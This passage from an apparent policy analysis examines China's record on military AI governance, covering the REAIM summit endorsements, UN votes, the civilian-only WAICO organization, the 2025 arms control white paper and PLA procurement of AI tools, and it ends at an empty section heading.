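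China did not endorse the Pathways even though it has no nuclear clause, which suggests that the clause was not the only obstacle. By then REAIM was asking for other things, including legal reviews and information about how states conduct them. The reviews should have been easy to accept because China already has a treaty obligation to conduct them, but telling other states how it does so would have been new.

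Even so, China could have signed the Pathways and disclosed nothing, because the transparency measures are voluntary and states need share only what is "consistent with national security". But signing would have exposed it to diplomatic pressure later. Once a government has endorsed the idea of a named official for military AI, foreign diplomats can keep asking who that official is.

### Who signed in 2026

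Thirty-five of the 85 countries at A Coruña had endorsed the Pathways when the summit closed on 5 February, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, puts the number at 40 by the end of the month. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) gives an undated list of 45 endorsers. They include three countries with nuclear weapons, Britain, France and Pakistan, and Pakistan is also a close partner of China.

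Support had fallen since 2024, when more than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint. Joyce Lee's *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* reported that 96 countries had sent officials to Seoul. China was not alone in declining that year either. India and Israel attended but did not sign, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI in Military* (2024), and the hosts had not invited Russia.

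Delegates at A Coruña told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said another reason was that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Her explanation fits China's record fairly well, since China accepted the most general of the three texts and declined the other two.

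Some press coverage obscures China's change from endorsing the 2023 document to declining the 2024 one. The Reuters report says that around 60 nations, "excluding China", endorsed a blueprint at the summits of 2023 and 2024. This treats two summits and two documents as one, and a reader would conclude that China had refused from the start. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* and RSIS both list China among the endorsers of 2023.

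### The reasons for declining

In September 2024, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the Seoul summit. Mao said that China had sent a delegation and explained its principles, and referred the reporters to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October 2023. Mao did not say why China had declined the Blueprint, Fox News (2024) reported. Xi's initiative may partly explain the decision, since China had no global AI initiative of its own to promote when it endorsed the Call in February 2023.

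In 2026 Li Chijiang, deputy head of the ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation to A Coruña. The ministry's readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, also contains no reason for declining to join the declaration. Li called on all countries to give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapons under human control and support the UN.

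The readout is more direct about China's own forces than the 2021 position paper was. In one sentence, Li said China would "advance military intelligentization", stay out of an AI arms race and "maintain policy transparency". But Li did not explain what would count as racing, or how an army that was building AI into its forces could show that it was not racing. A state could also maintain "policy transparency" by publishing its principles while keeping its weapons reviews secret, and the Pathways asked for information about those reviews.

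A fuller explanation came from Jin Liang, a reporter at Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee. Geopolitechs summarizes Jin's article, which is not a government statement, though a party newspaper is unlikely to stray far from what officials think. Jin gave two reasons that applied to both China and the United States:

- **Secrecy and checking.** Military AI involves closely guarded capabilities, so nobody could easily verify or enforce a rule. Each side fears that the other would break it.
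- **Generality.** The technology changes faster than the rules, and the declaration's broad principles do little about specific dangers such as autonomous weapons or a misjudgement in battle. Signing it would therefore be of limited value.

Jin added that, for China in particular, the declaration could lock in Western dominance of the technology. Jin also said that China was "rapidly catching up" in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it without unreasonable rules.

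The complaint about generality is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of an even vaguer text in 2023. It also conflicts with the worry about losing room to develop weapons, because a document too general to be worth signing would not restrict China. The objection about verification is stronger, because a promise that nobody can verify gives a rival little reason to hold back, as in the payoff table in the first section. That is a reason to expect little from other countries' signatures, but it does not mean China would lose much by signing, particularly when the text lets every state decide what to disclose.

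The most believable of Jin's reasons is that China needs room to catch up, which fits the orders in its five-year plans. Jin described the same motive less kindly in the American case, saying that Washington refused limits to protect its lead and keep its intentions ambiguous.

Jin and the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, both called the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Brekelmans told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop military AI and to work on its responsible use. A Chinese planner could have said the same of NATO to argue for developing military AI.

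### The American declaration of 2023

The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit in February 2023. The non-binding text covers practices such as legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

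The first version of the American declaration included a sentence on human control of nuclear decisions, which Washington removed before other states joined that November. The REAIM Blueprint used nearly the same words the following year and listed the declaration among worthwhile initiatives, alongside the CCW talks. Chinese officials could therefore have objected that the Blueprint borrowed American language and treated an American project as the equal of a UN forum. Jin accused Washington of preferring rules made in a "small circle" of allies. This objection might explain why China declined the Blueprint, since it does not apply to the Call, but none of this proves that it was the reason.

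### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly's First Committee votes on a resolution on military AI before the full Assembly does. The committee votes below are from 2023 and 2025.

| Committee vote | For, against, abstaining | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons, 2023** | 164, 5, 8 | Abstained | For | Against |
| **Autonomous weapons, 2025** (80/57) | 156, 5, 8 | Abstained | Against | Against |
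| **AI in the military domain, 2025** (80/58) | 163, 5, 5 | Did not vote against | Against | Against |
| **AI in nuclear command, 2025** (80/23) | 115, 8, 44 | Abstained | Against | Against |

Austria led the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, the first of its kind, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them. The United Nations record lists China among the eight states that abstained, along with Iran, Israel and North Korea, and shows India and Russia voting against. The United States voted in favour, according to *Large majority against killer robots* (2023).

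The 2025 resolution brought the subject closer to a treaty by calling on the CCW's members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). China abstained again, which is consistent with its condition that negotiations wait until the time is right, even though the resolution contained a warning about "the risk of an emerging arms race", China's main stated concern. In December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

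At the UN General Assembly, 161 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024)), and 163 voted for one in autumn 2026 (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). These totals do not show how China voted.

**AI in the military domain.** The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, sponsored resolutions on military AI in 2024 (79/239) and 2025 (80/58). According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegate told the committee that the main new element in 2025 was three days of informal talks in Geneva.

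Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution, according to Bjertén and Varella (2025) in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. They count 163 votes in favour, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166. China did not vote against the resolution, and it took part in the process the resolutions created. It submitted a paper under the first resolution, and Ambassador Shen Jian spoke at the Geneva talks in June 2026.

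The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. It explained its reversal by warning against "a global governance regime" for AI and saying that trying to settle the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty. The United States was objecting to the UN having any role at all, which China has never done.

**AI in nuclear command.** In 2025, Mexico proposed a resolution on the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems. Eight states voted against it: Argentina, Britain, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the eight, must have abstained. It was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against the resolution.

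The United States endorsed human control of nuclear decisions in Seoul a year before it opposed this resolution. China declined to endorse the Blueprint, later agreed with President Biden on the principle of human control, and then abstained on the resolution. Neither country's record shows that it is consistently willing to let other countries help write rules for nuclear weapons.

### Does a preference for the UN explain the record?

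Chinese officials often say that the UN should make the rules for AI, because every country has a seat there. In October 2026, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, again called for stronger multilateral arms control at the UN, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026).

Some of China's record is consistent with a preference for working through the UN. China did not join the American declaration or the last two REAIM texts, and in 2025 it did not vote against any of the three UN resolutions that the United States and Russia opposed. The two resolutions on military AI are close to a fair test of this preference, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both REAIM and the resolutions, and China joined the discussion when they brought the subject to the UN.

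How much states were asked to do explains China's choices at REAIM better than the forum does. The UN resolutions set up an exchange of views, whereas the Pathways listed things that armed forces should do. China also endorsed the Call to Action, which came from the same summits as the Pathways, outside the UN.

The 2023 abstention needs a different explanation, since that resolution asked for little more than a report. But it also opened a second forum for autonomous weapons in the General Assembly, which decides by majority rather than by consensus, as the CCW does. Beijing has consistently treated the CCW as the right place for the subject, as Gerald Mako notes for the Lieber Institute, and may have wanted to keep it there. The 2025 resolution should have eased that worry, because it backed the CCW's work and, to the regret of Stop Killer Robots, did not order more talks outside it. China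 still abstained, so its reservation by then was more likely about moving towards negotiations.

China behaves differently with texts it has written. In late October 2026, the First Committee approved a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, the fourth China has put to the Assembly since 2021. According to the news outlet Yicai, Mao Ning said it called for a stronger UN role, protected developing countries' right to technology and urged states to avoid restrictions that break their international obligations. The resolution contains no demands on the PLA and is aimed mainly at export controls.

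Weapons in space are a closer comparison. China and Russia proposed a treaty against them in 2008. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly voted 123 to 52 in 2025 to call for an early start to work based on an updated draft. The two governments promoted their own draft without waiting for the other major powers to agree that the time was right, whereas on autonomous weapons, where Austria and its partners lead the effort, China has asked everyone to agree on definitions and scope first.

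## China's proposals for global AI cooperation, and their treatment of military use

China's proposals for international cooperation on AI mostly concern civilian uses. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024, China led a UN resolution on helping developing countries use AI, and in July 2025 it presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The 2023 initiative has one sentence on military AI, and the action plan has none. The resolution and the WAICO agreement exclude military AI.

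### One sentence in 2023, none in 2025

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), asked all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using AI in the military field. This request follows a call to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. China had asked for much more in its 2021 position paper, where it warned against an arms race and "absolute military advantage", phrases that don't appear in the initiative. The ministry did ask for AI that "always remains under human control", but it addressed this to "R&D entities", in a passage about testing and explainable software.

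The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which the Foreign Ministry published on its website, has 13 points. None of them mentions military use.

| | 2023 initiative | 2025 action plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Military AI** | Countries, above all major ones, should be prudent | Not mentioned |
| **Human control** | Developers should keep AI under human control | AI should be "controllable", with no mention of by whom |
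| **Misuse** | By terrorists, extremists and organized crime | "Misuse and abuse", by nobody in particular |
| **Interference abroad** | Opposes using AI to spread disinformation or meddle in other countries' affairs | Not mentioned, apart from respect for sovereignty |
| **Technology barriers** | Opposes "exclusive groups", monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" |
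| **Sharing** | AI available to the public on open-source terms | Open-source communities, and an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology |
| **International bodies** | UN talks on an institution to govern AI | Early work by the UN's new AI panel and dialogue |
| **Practical help** | Assistance to developing countries, without details | Joint laboratories, training, shared data sets, data centres and clean power |

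The word "oppose" appears four times in the 2023 text and never in the 2025 plan. The plan omits almost everything in the earlier text that another government might read as criticism, along with the request for prudence in military use. Because the plan was issued in the name of the Shanghai conference, the aim may have been a text that nobody there would dispute. That explains the military omission less well, since few arms control proposals are less controversial than a request for prudence.

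The sentence is still Chinese policy, although it is missing from the longer and more practical of the two plans. China cited it as part of its position in its 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, and that November China (2025) sent the 2023 initiative to a UN commission on science and technology as its contribution to a discussion of AI.

The two texts differ little on the five questions. Neither mentions an arms race or the PLA, makes a commitment about military AI, defines control, or provides a way to verify compliance. The action plan sets no deadlines, even for its civilian goals.

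### A resolution for the "non-military domain"

The 2024 resolution concerns capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and data they need to use AI. The UN General Assembly stated in the preamble that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".

A US-led General Assembly resolution on safe AI that March had also limited the term "artificial intelligence systems" to the non-military domain. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set the rules for its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has the same limit. China's exclusion of military AI was therefore standard UN wording, and the United States had used it first. The exclusion is also clearer than the action plan's silence, because other governments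 can see from it that they have to raise military AI elsewhere.

The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said that American limits on investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster such an environment, and called on Washington to lift them. He also told reporters that the military side of AI was very important, though the resolution left it out.

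### Terrorists but not armies

In September 2025, Chinese cybersecurity bodies published the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, domestic guidance mainly for companies that develop and run AI systems. It covers fraud, cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI, and the danger that terrorists or extremists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Its risk categories do not include military use of AI.

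Under the framework, developers should address the risk that a chatbot will explain how to make nerve gas, but the framework does not cover a targeting program that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, even though that program could kill people in the hands of its intended user. China's civilian cybersecurity regulators do not command the PLA, which explains the omission. Foreign governments should not read the framework's strict language on human control as a rule for Chinese weapons.

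### WAICO in late 2026

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). The organization is based in Shanghai and operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026).

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, Xinhua reported, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described China as the first of 38 founding members to approve it. WAICO then still needed two more ratifications to exist in law, although Chinese officials had been describing it as "established" since the summer.

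Eight countries joined the original 29 within weeks. Five of the eight, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 members, of which 16 are in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa are members.

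The United States, every EU country, Japan, South Korea and India stayed out of WAICO. In *WAICO emerges*, András Hárs (2026) attributes the EU's absence to its own AI law, and India's to Pakistan's membership and India's preference for European rules as a model. He adds that UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke at the Shanghai conference in favour of stricter AI regulation but did not explicitly endorse WAICO.

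Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviewed the agreement article by article. Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO's functions include coordinating members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, matching countries that need technology with suppliers, and supporting open-source work. They do not include inspection or enforcement, although Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue binding principles without a new treaty.

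A Council of all the members will make decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide, provided that two thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. China would have no veto, whereas in the CCW it can by itself block a decision on autonomous weapons. China has accepted that it could lose a vote on civilian AI, though in a body that it proposed and hosts, and whose members mostly have far less AI technology.

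Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies, individuals and other governments may also give money if the Council approves. A member can leave with a year's notice.

### What China is offering

At the Shanghai conference of July 2026, China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). Divided evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN bloc of developing countries, that would be about 37 places each. That number could matter a good deal to a small ministry with no AI staff, but very little to a country as large as Brazil.

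Xi also promised cooperation centres with other regions and a weather-warning system that uses AI, as Veronika Blablová notes in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. The same week, the state planning commission and other departments issued a plan with measures in eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

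Most of this had been promised but not carried out by late 2026. Blablová thinks WAICO mainly groups together work that China already does with individual countries, and that it is too early to tell whether concrete projects will follow.

Open models are the exception. Companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have released capable models that anyone can download, run and adapt, and these have spread widely because they are cheap and have permissive licences. The companies have commercial reasons for releasing them, so the government's initiatives probably deserve little credit for their spread. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, nevertheless sees a national strategy to make open Chinese models the world's default and undercut American firms on price.

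Open release is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 position paper, in which China asked states to limit the spread of military AI, because a foreign army can download a public model as easily as a hospital can. Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan addresses this problem.

### The same official on two subjects

In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control and AI coordinator, addressed a UN dialogue on AI and human development in Xi'an. His speech, *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026), set out China's ideas on development, security, civilization and governance but did not mention armies or weapons. He quoted Xi as saying that AI must remain "under human control at all times", praised the UN's new panel and dialogue, and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolize AI.

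The meeting's topic partly explains this, but security was one of Sun's four themes. As an example of a new danger, he said that some AI models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure. Armed forces also plan such attacks. He asked all countries to guard against "misuse and malicious use", which leaves open whether a military cyberattack counts.

China raises military AI at the UN, as Ambassador Shen Jian did in Geneva that June, but in separate meetings from those on civilian AI. A development minister from a WAICO country who attends only the civilian meetings may never hear China discuss military AI.

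### Does the exclusion help agreement or protect the PLA?

The case for leaving military AI out is that more countries can then agree, and civilian projects, such as diagnostic software for a clinic in Zambia, don't have to wait for an agreement on military drones. The General Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution by consensus, with American support, but a year later the United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions on military AI described in the previous section. Russia is a founding member of WAICO and might well have refused to sign an agreement that included rules on weapons. Such rules would also have done little for China's security, because the United States and its allies are not members. The EU's AI Act likewise exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves out national defence.

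The critics in CEIAS's collection see China's proposals as a bid for influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, calls WAICO a parallel institution that will make China's state-centred approach to AI seem normal. Blablová expects it to give China a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Neither discusses the PLA, but their argument also applies to it, since China can build a reputation for responsible leadership on AI without restricting its armed forces. Sun's speech gives this some support, as he called China "a responsible major country" that "always honors its commitments" and gave only civilian examples.

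The need for agreement explains the resolution and WAICO well, since other governments had to vote or sign. It is a less convincing explanation for the action plan, because the request for prudence does not seem to have lost China any support in 2023. More likely, officials were by then handling military AI separately, since in 2025 China was also sending the UN a separate paper on it. This is normal diplomatic practice and does not indicate bad faith.

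Civilian technology can end up in military use, since China's five-year plans send civilian research to the military as well. Suppose a joint laboratory in Brazil develops software that lets a drone recognize diseased crops from the air. WAICO could support the project because it is civilian. If a Chinese arms company later adapted the software to recognize vehicles, WAICO would have no part in that work, but its functions also don't include tracking what members do with shared technology.

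International organizations that exclude weapons work can still guard against military use of civilian technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology, and its inspectors also check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. China has cited the nuclear treaties as a model, but WAICO copies only the part that gives countries access to technology. Inspections would be far harder to set up for AI, because diverting software leaves no physical material missing. Members could still have promised to keep joint projects in civilian use, a safeguard that the 2017 plan also lacked.

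### Opposing barriers and drafting export controls

China objected to "creating barriers" in AI in 2023 and called for their removal in 2025. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, computing clusters and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). The commerce ministry said that most Chinese AI technology would remain free to export and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

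The draft is narrower than the headline figure suggests. A school in Kenya could keep using a Chinese chatbot through a website or an app. It could also download a model a Chinese company had already made public, because the draft exempts technology in open-source releases or published papers. But the Chinese supplier would need permission for a Kenyan data centre to run a restricted model on its own machines. Open-source exports that do need a licence would go through a simpler procedure. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

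Beijing can argue that none of this contradicts its earlier statements. It accepted in 2022 that states may control exports, and the 2025 action plan promised an open flow only of "non-sensitive" technology. The plan did not define "sensitive", so the list of 23 is the first real indication of what the word covers. China objected to American controls as too broad and aimed at holding one country back, and a limited list with exemptions for public technology might avoid both problems.

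However, the draft weakens the complaint. American officials also say they restrict AI technology to prevent misuse, in their case by the PLA, and China now wants the same right to decide for itself which technology is too dangerous to sell. The October list is national, unlike the common lists China had wanted to discuss at the UN, and a WAICO member that disagreed with an entry would have to raise it with China's commerce ministry.

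## The 2025 arms control white paper and the claim that China is in no AI arms race

On 27 November 2025, China's State Council Information Office published a white paper on arms control, the country's third after those of 1995 and 2005. In a separate section headed "Military Applications of AI", the office wrote that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". The Chinese government had left military AI out of its global action plan four months earlier.

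The white paper's claim that China is in no AI arms race is a statement about China's own conduct, and the 2021 position paper made no such statement. Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as an arms race, which the white paper doesn't define. The PLA's purchasing documents show it trying out AI in almost every part of its work, partly to overcome American strengths. China is therefore in an arms race in the usual sense, though it may not be in the sense that Chinese documents imply.

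### "Rather it advances its military intelligence"

The sentence continues, "rather it advances its military intelligence". The white paper adds that China will build modern forces that suit trends in the "global military revolution", its national security, its practical defence needs and the state of its own military. "Military intelligence" here is almost certainly a translation of intelligentization, the building of AI into the armed forces, rather than a reference to spying. Li Chijiang paired intelligentization with the same promise at the REAIM summit the following February.

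The word "rather" presents intelligentization as an alternative to racing. On this account, China sets its pace by its own needs, whatever its rivals do. But an army can't follow trends in a global military revolution without watching other armies, and a country's security needs depend largely on threats from abroad.

In the late 2010s, the Chinese scholars Feng Yujun and Chen Yu had described the same revolution more bluntly. Chen was from the institute with ties to the Ministry of State Security. They wrote that the United States, Russia, China and other major powers were competing to catch up with the revolution, that all were speeding up the development and deployment of new weapons, and that a new kind of arms race was faintly taking shape.

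The paper China sent to the UN in 2025 is the best clue to what Beijing means by a race. In it, China asked countries not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage or to harm others' reasonable security interests, and put preventing an arms race under the same point. On this reading, a state is racing if it tries to dominate the others, so a state that was behind could build as fast as it liked without racing.

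The white paper assigns blame in a way that fits this meaning. In the opening chapter, the government accuses "a certain country", meaning the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" by constantly expanding its armaments, and thereby intensifying arms races around the world. Mokry notes that the 1995 and 2005 papers did not assign blame so directly.

The AI section does not contain the accusation, however. The Chinese government names an American programme, the Golden Dome, when it discusses missile defence, but it does not say who used the drone swarms and "intelligent weapon platforms" that the AI section mentions in recent wars. Its only complaints in that section are about trade: technology barriers, ideological lines and an overstretched idea of national security.

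All three white papers state that China never takes part in any form of arms race, as Mokry shows, so the sentence on AI extends an old promise to a new field. China has meanwhile rearmed quickly. In *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the "new era"*, written for the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the physicist Alessandro Pascolini objects that the government does not explain how the promise fits with that rearmament, beyond asserting that a stronger Chinese military is good for peace.

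### What China offers on nuclear weapons and in space

The government is much more specific in other parts of the same white paper.

| | Nuclear weapons | Outer space | Military AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Draft text** | A treaty on mutual no-first-use, which China sent to the other four recognized nuclear powers in 1994 | A treaty against weapons in space, drafted with Russia in 2008 and revised in 2014 | None |
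| **Limit on China's own forces** | No first use; no use or threats against states without nuclear weapons; no nuclear tests | None beyond existing obligations, but China wants a binding treaty | No "arms race", without a definition |
| **Notice to other states** | Of ballistic missile launches | Of spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere and possible collisions | None |
| **Data** | Six reports under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the white paper gives no warhead numbers | Registration of objects launched into space | None |

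The government's promise not to race is also more specific for nuclear weapons than for AI. On nuclear weapons, it promises not to race "in terms of level of expenditure, quantity, or scale", which a foreign analyst could try to test by counting missile silos or estimating budgets. The promise about AI includes no such measures, so an analyst would not know what to count.

Advance notice is the easiest of these practices to copy. In September 2024 China warned other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, reducing the risk that someone would mistake the test for an attack. It could give a similar warning before a large drone-swarm exercise, much as Colin Kahl proposed in the Brookings article, without revealing how the software works.

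The nuclear and space policies also have gaps. Pascolini points out that nobody can verify no-first-use, because China does not publish the operational details. The draft space treaty would ban placing weapons in orbit and using force against satellites, but a state could still keep ground-based missiles capable of hitting satellites. China destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in 2007. Other governments can still examine the draft treaty clause by clause and point out what it leaves out.

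In Geneva in 2022, China proposed a ban on one class of autonomous weapons. The proposal is narrow, but it is still China's most concrete idea on AI arms control. The white paper does not mention it. The government writes only that China takes part in the expert group's work and has contributed to the group's guiding principles.

The white paper also calls for verification of a treaty on nuclear bomb material, the biological weapons convention, and cuts by the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals. It does not call for verification on AI. One explanation is that software is much harder to check, though the government doesn't make that argument.

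The paper is also clearer about timing on nuclear weapons. China says it will join nuclear disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe", a phrase it has also used about autonomous weapons, but here it specifies that the largest nuclear powers must first make deep, verifiable and binding cuts. Washington may reject that condition.

China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, so it has had far longer to work out a policy on them than on AI. That is a fair reason for not having an AI treaty ready, but a weaker one for leaving out a proposal that China had already made.

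### AI in nuclear command

The nuclear section does not mention AI. The government writes there that it is improving strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response, all of which AI could speed up. It also writes that it has strict safeguards against an accidental or unauthorized launch and that command is highly centralized under the Central Military Commission.

According to Pascolini, observers see the improvements as a sign that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. Its leaders might then have only minutes to decide, and would depend heavily on any computer that assessed the warning.

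A year before the white paper, Xi had agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The white paper does not repeat that principle in its nuclear section or its AI section, though doing so would have required no new commitment. The AI section does require "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, which may cover nuclear missiles but would not obviously cover an early-warning computer, since it is not a weapon.

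The stated purpose of human control, "to prevent unauthorized actions", is also narrow. It would rule out a drone that attacks without orders, but not one that hits the wrong building while following orders.

### The five questions

| | 2025 white paper, section on military AI |
|---|---|
| **Does it name an arms race, and who causes it?** | Yes, but it blames nobody for an AI arms race. Elsewhere in the paper, the government blames the United States for arms races in general. |
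| **Does it include China's own forces?** | Yes. China is building AI into them. |
| **Does it make a commitment?** | In form only. Without a definition of a race, other states cannot tell whether China has kept its word. |
| **Does it define its key terms?** | No |
| **Does it provide for checking, transparency or a date?** | No. It mentions quality control and a "risk response mechanism" without saying who would run them or when. |

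### What the PLA has tried to buy

Purchasing documents are the most detailed public evidence of what the PLA is doing with AI. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the notices and checked a sample of the extracted data by hand.

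The 2,090 notices that gave a price added up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract. In all, 1,560 organizations won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, almost three quarters were companies that report no state ownership, but the biggest suppliers were state-owned arms companies and military universities.

Purchases increased over the two years. Data for the months before May 2023 are missing, so the comparison covers May to December of each year. The number of awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or 20 percent, although McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent.

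This is weak evidence of a race. It covers only two years, and the PLA may have published more notices without buying more. The sums are also tiny for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Most of its AI spending is probably in secret contracts and large weapons programmes, which the researchers could not see.

A companion study is more revealing because it covers what the PLA asked for. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years, in which the PLA invited companies to bid for AI-related work. They read a large subset closely, concentrating on command, intelligence and targeting. The requests included:

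- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
- software to recognize submarines and other underwater targets from sonar
- algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit, which would help to track it and possibly to target it
- a system for making deepfakes, with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages

Probasco and colleagues found an emphasis on countering American advantages, especially at sea and in space. This bears directly on the white paper because it suggests that the PLA chooses what to build partly in response to what the United States has. The finding is partly an inference, though, since a buyer can request better sonar software without saying whose submarines it wants to find.

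The PLA reportedly wants AI to advise commanders partly because it doubts its officers' judgement. In the white paper, the government says that people, not weapons, should decide the outcome of a war. But an officer may hesitate to overrule an AI system that his superiors bought because they doubted his judgement.

Many projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The researchers do not know which projects succeeded or whether any unit uses the results. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets, and no document included a request for a major weapons system. The study therefore can't show whether the PLA is buying weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

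The PLA published these requests to attract bids from companies that had never worked for it. They are no longer online, but while they were, foreigners could learn far more about Chinese military AI from them than from the white paper.

### DeepSeek in military tenders

In October 2025, Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated the use of DeepSeek models, and one referred to its rival Qwen. Two dozen tenders and patents were about drones that recognize and track targets or fly in formation with little human involvement.

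Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this or establish whether companies had built all the products in the documents, and a patent does not prove that a device works.

The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from the same month, found dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools over six months on a PLA platform. The platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or more than four million over that period. The Jamestown Foundation calls adoption "nascent".

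The same study found warnings from experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy that one DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other defence institutes wanted strict testing and safeguards for human authority before the PLA relied on such models. These concerns are some of the best evidence that human control matters inside the PLA and is not only diplomatic language, though researchers' advice does not bind commanders.

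By April 2026 American researchers were more confident. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* concludes from three years of procurement documents that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. The documents show what the military wanted to install, but not whether soldiers are using it. CSET was also arguing for tighter limits on chip sales, and evidence of military use strengthens that argument.

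### What the PLA has shown and fielded

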